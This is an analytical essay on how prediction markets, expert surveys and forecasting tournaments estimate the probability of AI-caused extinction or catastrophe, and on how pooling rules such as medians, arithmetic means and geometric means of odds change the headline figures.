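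When β is zero in the model, people disagree but are right on average. Makers then profit from takers with extreme beliefs, especially on the cheapest contracts, which is the opposite of what happened. The model fits the data well only when β is between about 0.06 and 0.12. So differing beliefs alone don't explain the losses on Kalshi, although they could explain much of the bias in a parimutuel pool.

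Bürgi and colleagues call this bias modest, and for likely events it is. With a β of 0.09, the average belief about a 40% event is 40.9%, but for a 0.1% event it would be 4.6%. They fitted the model to price bands ten cents wide, so it isn't reliable for probabilities that small. β also might not measure a shared habit of exaggeration, because random error raises the average belief near zero too. The model assumes symmetric errors, which can even produce negative probabilities, so any upward push from noise would show up in β.

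Some people may judge the odds correctly and buy longshots because they enjoy the chance of a large win. Prices alone don't show whether buyers have this taste or are making a mistake, and Kalshi's data don't identify the traders. On Polymarket, some accounts buy longshots habitually. The 10% of accounts with the strongest past tendency to do so made 26.6% of the next month's cheap purchases. Their returns were about the same as other buyers', so they don't seem to be unusually bad at picking them.

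Traders may also be drawn to the word "Yes". Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly end in No. Edelstein (2026) reports in *Study's Finding* that traders in markets about a particular person or company bought Yes about 61% of the time, and Yes won about 32% of the time. Those figures alone don't show a mistake, since Yes would have been a fair bet at 32 cents. But market makers earned extra profits in those markets, which Bartlett and O'Hara attribute to the excess betting on Yes. A contract on a disaster would have the same structure, since Yes would be the more exciting outcome.

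Fees take a larger share of the stake on cheap contracts. A Kalshi taker who bought 100 contracts at 5 cents each paid a fee of 34 cents, or almost 7% of the $5 stake. At 95 cents each, the same fee was only 0.4% of the stake. But fees can't be the main cause of the losses on cheap contracts. Kalshi's makers paid no fees during the period studied and still lost on these contracts, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses on Polymarket in markets without reported fees.

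In a thesis at Aalto University, Bergring attributes the bias to fees together with tick sizes, the smallest steps by which a price can move. The tick clearly matters below 1%. If prices move in whole cents, a bet on a 0.1% risk costs at least ten times what it is worth. But rounding can't explain a 60% loss on bets priced at 8 cents, because it adds less than a cent to the price.

The last explanation for the bias is that a bet ties up money until the market closes. The bias should then fade as the deadline approaches, which fits Intrade and the general trend in Le's slopes but not Kalshi's short contracts. Over ten days, tying up money that could earn 4% a year elsewhere forgoes only about 0.1% in interest, yet buyers of cheap contracts lost heavily even at the final price. Polymarket also has events where sellers can use the same collateral for several contracts, and longshot losses were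 no smaller there. Tied-up capital therefore seems unimportant for bets lasting days, but it can be the most important factor for bets lasting years.

### Money tied up for four years

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens within four years, and the true chance is 0.1%. The exchange pays no interest on stakes, and traders can safely earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar invested elsewhere would grow to about $1.17 (1.04⁴) in four years.

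Someone who buys Yes at a price P gets back 0.1 cents on average. To do at least as well as the other investment, the buyer needs

0.001 / P ≥ 1.17, so P can be at most about 0.09 cents.

Someone who buys No pays 1 − P and gets back 99.9 cents on average. This buyer needs

0.999 / (1 − P) ≥ 1.17, so P must be at least 14.6 cents.

At any price between 0.09% and 14.6%, neither side has a worthwhile trade, even if everyone knows that the chance is 0.1%. For a probability q, a yearly return r and a wait of T years, the lower limit is q/(1 + r)^T and the upper limit is 1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T. The range widens quickly with time:

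| Time until the contract pays | Highest price worth paying for Yes | Lowest price at which No is worth buying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.10% | 0.43% |
| 1 year | 0.096% | 3.9% |
| 4 years | 0.085% | 14.6% |
| 10 years | 0.068% | 32.5% |
| 74 years (until about 2100) | 0.005% | 94.5% |

The upper limit hardly depends on the event. Someone certain it would never happen would still want a price of at least 14.5 cents before betting against it for four years. Sceptics who think the chance is one in a million may therefore leave the contract at 5 cents because they have better uses for their money, so we can't infer from that price that they accept a 5% chance.

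Trades can still take place inside the range. A buyer who believes the chance is 10% would pay up to 8.5 cents. The seller at that price needs some other motive, such as enjoyment or a plan to get out early. Someone who sells at 8 cents and buys back at 4 cents six months later makes 4 cents on a stake of 92 cents, a return of more than 4%. But this seller is betting on what other traders will pay, and can lose money even if the event never happens.

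Interest on stakes would solve most of this. If the exchange paid 4%, both limits would move back to 0.1%. The one-cent tick would remain, so a Kalshi-style market still couldn't show a price below 1%.

### Bets on extinction

Nobody can collect a winning bet on human extinction, so a Yes share is worthless to buyers, however likely extinction is, unless they hope to resell it beforehand.

The prices No buyers will accept don't reflect the chance of extinction either. No has won in every future where its buyer is alive to spend money, so to the buyer the contract works like a bond that pays $1 in four years. The alternative investment is also worthless after extinction, so the risk cancels out of the comparison. The No buyer wants a Yes price of at least 14.5 cents whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 50%.

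The probability of extinction now has no effect on either side's calculation. The price could be anywhere from the lowest tick to 14.5 cents, depending on who trades for fun or expects to resell, so it is not evidence of the risk or of how likely informed people think extinction is.

Catastrophes that leave survivors are a less extreme case. A buyer who thinks the exchange would have only an even chance of paying out afterwards will pay at most half as much. Others might pay extra for the contract as insurance. Someone with logarithmic utility who would lose half their wealth in the disaster values a dollar twice as much then as in normal times, and would pay up to 0.2 cents for a 0.1% chance of $1, ignoring the wait for payment. We don't know which effect would be larger.

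Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 real-money contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that help to monitor ordinary risks such as military strikes, measles outbreaks and bank failures, with $3.8 billion of trading between them. No real-money contract on human extinction from AI appears to be trading, which is unsurprising because it would have no natural buyers.

Play-money sites do have related questions. One of them, *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, starts from the assumption that continued AI development leads to catastrophe by default. The rules say that on 30 December 2035 the market will settle on the option that best describes the main reason for humanity's survival, judged as far as possible by public evidence and expert consensus. An undated snapshot shows these prices:

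| Reason for survival | Price |
|---|---|
| AI winter (a long slump in AI progress) | 33% |
| Benign superintelligence | 27% |
| Effective international moratorium | 17% |
| Other | 23% |

The prices add up to 100% because they are probabilities conditional on humanity surviving. They would be the same whether traders thought survival was 99.9% likely or 10% likely, so they don't measure the risk. A trader who thinks AI was never that dangerous can only buy "Other".

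In *scrooge mcduck's shortform*, a forum user wishes for efficient markets that show the risk of death from AI over time, much as bond yields vary with the length of a loan. The user offers some substitutes on Manifold, a play-money site, chosen to depend less on whether bettors survive to collect.

Real-money exchanges could list short-term contracts on smaller AI disasters, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack causing a set amount of damage within a month. Winners could collect, and the cost of waiting would be small. But if the monthly chance were 0.1%, the price would probably sit at the one-cent minimum, and readers couldn't tell that chance apart from one in a million. The market would be more informative if the damage threshold were low enough that the chance of reaching it was several per cent.

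Two people who disagree about extinction can also avoid the problem of collection by having the sceptic pay first. The sceptic gives the worried person $100 now, and the worried person repays it with interest in four years if humanity is still here. At 4% a year, the sceptic wants at least $117. Someone who puts the chance of extinction in that time at 10% and can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere would promise up to $130, because they expect to repay only nine times in ten. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would promise only about 12 cents more than the sceptic's minimum, and even a slight doubt about whether the borrower will repay would outweigh those 12 cents.

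## Surveys and tournaments on AI catastrophe

No market can price human extinction, so published probabilities of it come from asking people. The main sources are a forecasting tournament from 2022, a series of surveys of AI researchers, and a panel that has answered regular questions since 2025. The headline figure from each is usually the median. Other ways of pooling the same answers would give very different figures, but who is asked, and what they are asked, can change the result even more.

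### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Published accounts differ on whether there were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts or the reverse. There must have been 89 superforecasters, because the public data contain AI extinction forecasts from 88 of them. The experts came from several fields, and only 29 people answered the AI extinction question as AI experts.

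Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that this works badly for existential risk, because outcomes take a long time to be known and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. Forecasters could also win prizes for good written arguments.

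There were four stages. People forecast alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in teams that mixed superforecasters with experts, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The extinction question asked whether AI would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. These were the medians:

| AI causes extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
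| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The tournament also asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. For an AI catastrophe of that size by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 2.13%, more than five times their median for extinction from AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in months of discussion. If the two groups had disagreed because each held evidence the other lacked, sharing it should have brought them closer. That they stayed apart is a reason not to treat the spread in their forecasts as private information that an analyst can recover by extremizing.

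Some participants shared very little, so this reason isn't conclusive. One participant recalled that only about a third of their team joined the discussion. Another saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right.

The participants also shared much of their evidence. The briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant suspected that others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% as the highest they could respectably give. Another thought that about an eighth of their team had taken the researcher Joe Carlsmith's published calculation, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps, and put in their own numbers.

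A median can depend heavily on who is included. A follow-up survey drew answers from 78 superforecasters and, on the main extinction question, 21 AI experts. In the earlier tournament, the median forecast was 0.225% among these superforecasters and 2% among these experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. Leaving out about ten of the 88 superforecasters therefore lowered their median by two-fifths, even though no individual forecast had changed.

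The follow-up also asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can fully substitute for human labour, would exist by 2070. Under this assumption, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose to 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The gap narrowed only from a factor of nine to six, so most of their disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived. The comparison is rough, because the follow-up question didn't require AI to be the cause of extinction.

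### Other pools of the tournament's answers

The superforecasters' median doesn't show how widely their answers varied. Their highest estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest non-zero estimate. At least a tenth of them said 0.00002% or less, and some said exactly zero.

Even after an analyst replaces the zeros, other very low answers can greatly lower the geometric mean of odds. If a tenth of a panel says 0.00002% instead of 0.38%, that mean falls by almost two-thirds. The arithmetic mean falls by only 0.04 percentage points, and the median may not change.

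A forum user combined the superforecasters' answers with the domain experts' and left out seven zeros. At the high end, 5% of the remaining answers were 37% or higher. Those answers alone add at least 1.7 percentage points to the arithmetic mean of the whole group, including the zeros. The mean must therefore be more than four times the superforecasters' median, whatever the other answers were.

The spread was even wider for earlier dates, with the AI experts' probabilities of extinction by 2030 covering about ten orders of magnitude. The choice of pooling rule therefore changes the pooled estimate by the largest factor for the nearest dates, where an estimate would be most useful to someone deciding what to do now.

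### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them answered. The surveys use several wordings, which they assign to respondents at random. These are the 2023 results:

| Question | Answers | Mean | Median |
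|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI that outperforms humans at everything has an extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third row can't describe a more likely event than the first. Yet its median is twice as high. The difference in means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in who got which question. Naming a particular route to disaster probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

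The last question asked respondents to assume that such AI exists and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean probability of the extremely bad outcome is little more than half the mean for the first question, but the median is 5% for both. The matching medians suggest that the median is robust, but they could also result from many people giving the round answer of 5%. In that case, the answers above and below 5% could change a lot without moving the median.

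For the first question, ordinary scatter in the answers could produce nearly all of the gap between the mean and the median. The middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points, which fits quartiles of 1% and 20%. The median, 5%, is almost exactly halfway between those quartiles on the log odds scale. A normal distribution of log odds with those quartiles has a standard deviation of about 2.4. Converted back to probabilities, it has a mean of about 16% and a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, which match the survey's figures of 16.2% and 23.

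Symmetric scatter around 5% could therefore explain the entire gap, although researchers with different theories about AI could have produced the same distribution.

This fitted distribution would also put the geometric mean of odds near 5%, but the true figure depends heavily on the smallest answers. In *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and points out that this hardly affects the median or the mean. But if the lowest quarter of respondents really believed figures a thousand times smaller than they gave, the geometric mean of odds would drop from 5% to about 0.9%, while the arithmetic mean would lose at most a quarter of a percentage point.

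Grace doubts that answers of 5% also stand for tiny numbers, because someone who thinks the probability is 0.0001% and wants to write a whole number would presumably choose 0% or 1%. This is a fair point about rounding, but asking for percentages instead of odds could still have a broader effect on answers.

### Researchers who didn't answer

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey didn't take part, and critics worry that people who fear AI were more likely to respond. Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Grace adds that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

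That last comparison is the strongest, because people who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to join a survey to promote their view of it. It makes a large bias in the median implausible but can't rule one out, because so many people didn't respond that the median of the whole profession depends mostly on their views.

Uneven response rates can distort the arithmetic mean more than the median. Suppose a tenth of all researchers would say 50% and the rest would average 5%. The true mean is 9.5%. If the worried tenth are twice as likely to respond, the survey's mean becomes 13.2%, while the median stays among the less worried majority's answers. Some known differences in response can lower the estimate instead. For example, researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded less often than average and gave higher median risks.

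The 2023 answers are three years old, and the results of the 2024 round were still unpublished in late 2025. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. We can't convert that into a probability of catastrophe, because someone could want a slowdown if they put the risk at 50%, or if they put it at 1% and consider that far too high.

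### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a more current source. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public expect from AI. Superforecasters also take part. In the wave of May and June 2026, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises, panelists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. The event was again the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median experts said:

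| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

Getting a single number from this table requires deciding how likely each scenario is. If someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and treats everything else as slow progress, their risk by 2100 is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. If they give rapid progress a 60% chance, it is 6.8%. The arithmetic mean is correct here, despite its faults for combining different people's forecasts, because one person's overall probability must equal the weighted average of their probabilities in each scenario. Applying the formula to group medians gives only an approximation, since the experts who expect rapid progress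 may not be the ones who consider it most dangerous.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Superforecasters gave a higher median than experts, so their low extinction forecasts in 2022 don't reflect a general tendency to play down harm from AI.

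The definition of catastrophe can easily affect an estimate more than the choice of pooling rule does. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers the 2026 study of 272 experts, in which a catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic within five years. A financial loss alone could meet that standard, so those figures are little help in estimating the chance that 10% of humanity dies.

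In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, then rated it again nine months later. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Because the same people answered both times, the rise can't have come from worried people joining the panel or sceptics leaving it. Most surveys of AI risk can't separate changes in opinion from changes in who takes part.

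### Who is on the panel

The clearest case of selection comes from a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of identical surveys taken before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

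Their main question used the AI Impacts wording for extinction or severe disempowerment and added the assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The table compares the answers with those of the researchers and of 59 attendees of a 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. The summit's question covered extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100.

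| Panel | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience before the talk | 50% | 51% |
| Harvard audience after the talk | 70% | 57% |

Switching between the median and the mean changes a panel's result by at most a factor of about three, while switching panels changes the median by up to a factor of 14. The Harvard audience and the researchers were already tenfold apart before Soares spoke, so persuasion explains only a small part of the gap.

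Besides selection, the assumption of unimpeded development and the survey's format probably raised the Harvard answers. Respondents chose among seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%". The analysis counted everyone in that range as 2.5% when calculating the mean, so it would have treated a belief of one in a million as one in 40. But the format can't explain why the typical attendee chose 40–60% before the event. People who come to hear that AI will kill everyone are not typical of the public, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge.

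After the talk, the median was higher than the mean, the reverse of the usual pattern. Most answers were above 50%, so low answers had more room to pull the mean down than high ones had to pull it up. The median was therefore not the more cautious choice for this panel.

At the summit, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, which suggests a geometric mean of odds between 25% and 30%. All three simple pools therefore fall between 25% and 34%. They are this close because the answers were not very scattered, which is no evidence that the answers were right. The lowest answer was 5%, so the pools included nobody who took the sceptics' view. The published results cover only people who agreed to share their answers.

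Selection affected the 2022 tournament too. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to existential risk. One participant said the organisers seemed to have counted them as a superforecaster by mistake. Other skilled forecasters can also reach very different figures. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* points out that 13 forecasters from the group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Their question differed from the tournament's, but the gap between 25% and 2.13% is too large to attribute to wording without further evidence.

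Some sceptics are missing from surveys and tournaments because they refuse to give a number. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid, but has declined to state a probability. If refusals are more common among sceptics, every pooling rule will overstate the average view, and recruiting more people who are willing to answer won't correct this.

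Organisers can also determine a median by choosing how many people to invite from each camp. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Pooling the two figures equally gives 10% by the arithmetic mean and 1.7% by the geometric mean of odds. The median of such a split panel falls in the larger camp, so one or two extra invitations could move it from well below 1% to well above 10%.

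### The 2025 accuracy check

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had settled by mid-2025. Four concerned AI progress, including three standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened, and what the superforecasters' figure becomes if we extremize it away from 50% by a factor of 1.5:

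| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Superforecasters, extremized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 2.1% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 3.2% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 11% |

Raising the olympiad forecast's odds of 0.0235 to the power of 1.5 gives 0.0036, which would have increased the logarithmic penalty from 3.8 to 5.6. Extremizing would have made all four forecasts worse, although a similar factor had improved average scores on Metaculus. Extremizing away from a base rate of 1% would instead have raised the olympiad forecast to 3.5%, which is in the right direction but still very low.

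The four questions all depended on how fast language models improved, and forecasters who expected faster progress did better on all of them. The outcomes are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four. They would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent, but are weaker evidence than that for considering the experts' 3% for extinction more credible than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

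The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts about climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but they were more accurate only about AI. Across all the questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

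The check does support taking a median, which was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. Individual forecasters had failed to beat an algorithm that always predicts no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median may have beaten that algorithm slightly, but it didn't beat one that extended existing trends. These results support pooling forecasts over relying on one person's, but they don't show which pooling method works best for probabilities below 1%.

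The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their long-range estimates of extinction risk were all close to zero. Giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters would therefore leave the pooled estimate roughly unchanged.

Accurate forecasts of AI progress aren't enough to estimate the risk of extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another panel, in which three-quarters of members gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate in 2025. But estimating the risk of extinction also requires judging whether AI systems would try to take control, whether people would stop them, and whether anyone would survive, and benchmark scores don't test those judgements.

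The underestimates give some reason to raise the superforecasters' figure. In the follow-up survey, they gave 0.225% overall and 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. If they have since become more confident that it will arrive by then, their overall estimate should move towards 1%, a rise of up to about fourfold. For a larger rise, they would have to change their minds about what happens after AGI arrives, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

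### Predicting other people's answers

The tournament's reciprocal scores seem to offer another way to identify the best forecasters. Among both superforecasters and experts, people who were better at predicting the others' answers gave lower estimates of risk:

| AI extinction | Median of the whole group | Median of the best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% |
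| AI experts, by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0003% |

If this skill is a sign of accuracy, an analyst should give these people more weight, which would lower the pooled risk several-fold. Some evidence links the skill to accuracy on short-range questions, where researchers can check the answers. Someone who predicts others' forecasts well has probably understood the arguments on both sides, which should help them answer the question itself.

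But people can also score well without knowing anything about the risk. If everyone assumes the others think as they do, the winners will be those whose own answers happen to be closest to the group medians. If those medians are 0.38% and 3%, someone who says 1% will beat someone who says 20%, even if the true risk is 20%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people who were strongly worried about AI made an error of this kind, overestimating others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

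This can't be the whole explanation, because the best scorers' answers would then be close to the medians, and the best superforecasters' median of 0.088% was well below both. Some other trait, perhaps more care with small numbers, may lower people's own estimates and also help them predict other people's.

The superforecasters' overall advantage in reciprocal scoring is weaker evidence than it looks. They were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. They predicted the experts' forecasts about as well as the experts did, which could count in their favour but doesn't show that they understood AI better.

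Short-range accuracy also fails to show that forecasters with high reciprocal scores are closer to the truth about risk. Forecasters with higher reciprocal scores tended to be more accurate on short-range questions and to give lower estimates of risk. If the low estimates came from general forecasting skill, we would expect accurate short-range forecasters to give low estimates too, but the check on 38 questions found no such link. The samples are also tiny, since a fifth of the 29 AI experts is about six people.

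In early results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, some questions asked forecasters to predict what panelists would say, but the reports presented the answers as ordinary probabilities, which can mislead readers. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected this after a reader objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. A forecaster who expects 40% of a panel to choose a scenario may personally give that scenario a 5% chance.

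## A re-analysis of AI risk estimates: 1.6% or 9.7%

Most surveys on AI catastrophe ask people for its probability directly. Another approach is to break the catastrophe into steps, ask for the probability of each, and multiply. An analyst can pool the answers before or after multiplying, and the order can change the result tenfold.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Bates used the geometric mean of odds to estimate a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The arithmetic mean of the same simulated forecasts is 9.7%. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder whose own central estimate was 15%. The fund had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its plans, so its response to the essay could depend on which mean it accepted.

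The essay later won a $25,000 third prize from another funder (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Schukraft adds that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Readers who replied to the announcement were divided about this essay.

### Six steps and 42 people

The steps come from Joe Carlsmith's calculation, which some participants in the 2022 tournament had also used. Bates looked for alternative models and found only ten reviews of Carlsmith's, all using the same steps. In *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates*, an October 2022 forum discussion, a reader pointed to a spreadsheet of the reviewers' numbers. But Carlsmith had estimated the risk by 2070, accounting for the chance that nobody would build such advanced AI by then. The Future Fund wanted the risk assuming AGI exists, so Bates ran a new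 survey.

It drew 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates pooled the answers to each question with the geometric mean of odds. "Aligned" in the table means that an AI system has the goals its builders intended.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones happen | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
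| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive to use | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six multiplied together | 18.7% | 29.6% |
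| The same catastrophe, asked about directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates then used a technique from a 2018 paper on alien civilisations by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. A computer separately picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions. It multiplies the six answers to get one simulated forecast, which usually combines the views of several people. Bates repeated this 5,000 times.

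Just over half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds of all the simulated forecasts was 1.6%.

### Why so many forecasts came out low

Bates explains the low results with an example. Multiplying four answers of 60% and one of 10% gives 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged. Six answers of 60% would have given 4.7%. One low answer therefore sharply lowers the product, and high answers can't raise it again because none can exceed 100%.

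A few low answers are enough to produce this effect. Ten of the 42 respondents (24%) gave at least one step a probability below 10%, for a total of 19 such answers out of roughly 250. Picking each step separately spreads those 19 answers over more forecasts, so roughly 37% of the simulated forecasts would contain at least one.

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very small products, so these answers had a large effect on the headline estimate. Leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the result from 1.6% to about 7%. This removed only about four people's answers at each end.

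The arithmetic mean works differently. If the computer picks the steps independently, the average product equals the product of the averages:

mean of (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆) = mean of p₁ × mean of p₂ × … × mean of p₆.

We can therefore get 9.7% without any simulation, by multiplying the arithmetic means of the six sets of answers. How widely the answers scatter around those means makes no difference. For example, if half the people say 10% and half say 90% for each of two steps, the products of independent draws average 25%, the same as if everyone had said 50%.

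The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes entirely from which pooling rule the analyst applies and when, although Bates presents it as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. The 18.7% comes from pooling each step with the geometric mean of odds, which gives extra weight to answers close to 100%. For answers of 60% and 99.9%, the arithmetic mean is 80% and the geometric mean of odds is 97.5%. Using the arithmetic mean at each step instead lowers the final result to 9.7%. Pooling the products of the steps with the geometric mean then lowers it to 1.6%. Uncertainty about the steps widens the range of simulated forecasts, but it doesn't lower their average.

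### When the same people are high on every step

Picking each step separately assumes that a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answers to the others. Suppose instead that a worried person gives 90% for each of two steps and a sceptic gives 10% for each. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%. Picking each step separately gives four equally likely results: 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%.

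| | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers multiplied | 41% | 41% | 17% |
| Each step picked separately | 25% | 9% | 13% |

Half of the separate picks combine one person's optimism with the other's pessimism and give 9%, which neither person believes. This makes the forecasts less spread out, and all three pools fall. If the two people had worried about different steps, with one giving 90% and 10% and the other 10% and 90%, mixing would have raised the arithmetic mean, because each person's own product would be 9% while the separate picks would still average 25%.

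More steps make the problem worse. One reader of the essay imagined a person who gives 10% for each of six steps and another who gives 99% for each. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If we instead pick the answer for each step at random from either person, the mean is 2.6%, because only one forecast in 64 takes all six answers from the person who gave 99%.

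The reader added that if the worried person turned out to be wrong about the first step, we should trust that person less on the other five. Picking each answer separately can't reflect this, because it treats one person's six answers as if they came from six different people.

In reply to readers, the essay's author published the correlations between answers and multiplied each respondent's six answers together. The answers were more positively correlated than chance would produce, and most of the correlation involved the question about alignment. Some people skipped questions, so the rows below are not exactly comparable.

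| Order of pooling | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pool each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Pick steps from different people, multiply, then pool | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then pool | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Pool the direct answers | not published | 23.2% |

Keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.7% to 17.3%, so mixing different people's answers had cut it by almost half. The geometric mean rises less, from 1.6% to 2.3%. The author thought an error of this size was tolerable because the estimates were already uncertain by a factor of ten. That seems fair for the 1.6%, but the 9.7% that critics usually propose instead also depends on the faulty assumption that answers can be mixed across people.

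The last column shows a larger problem. For the same people and the same risk, using the same pooling rule, we get 2.3% if we multiply each person's step estimates and then pool the results, and 23.2% if we pool their direct estimates. Bates considers the survey answers consistent because 23.2% is close to 18.7%, but we get 18.7% only by pooling each step before multiplying.

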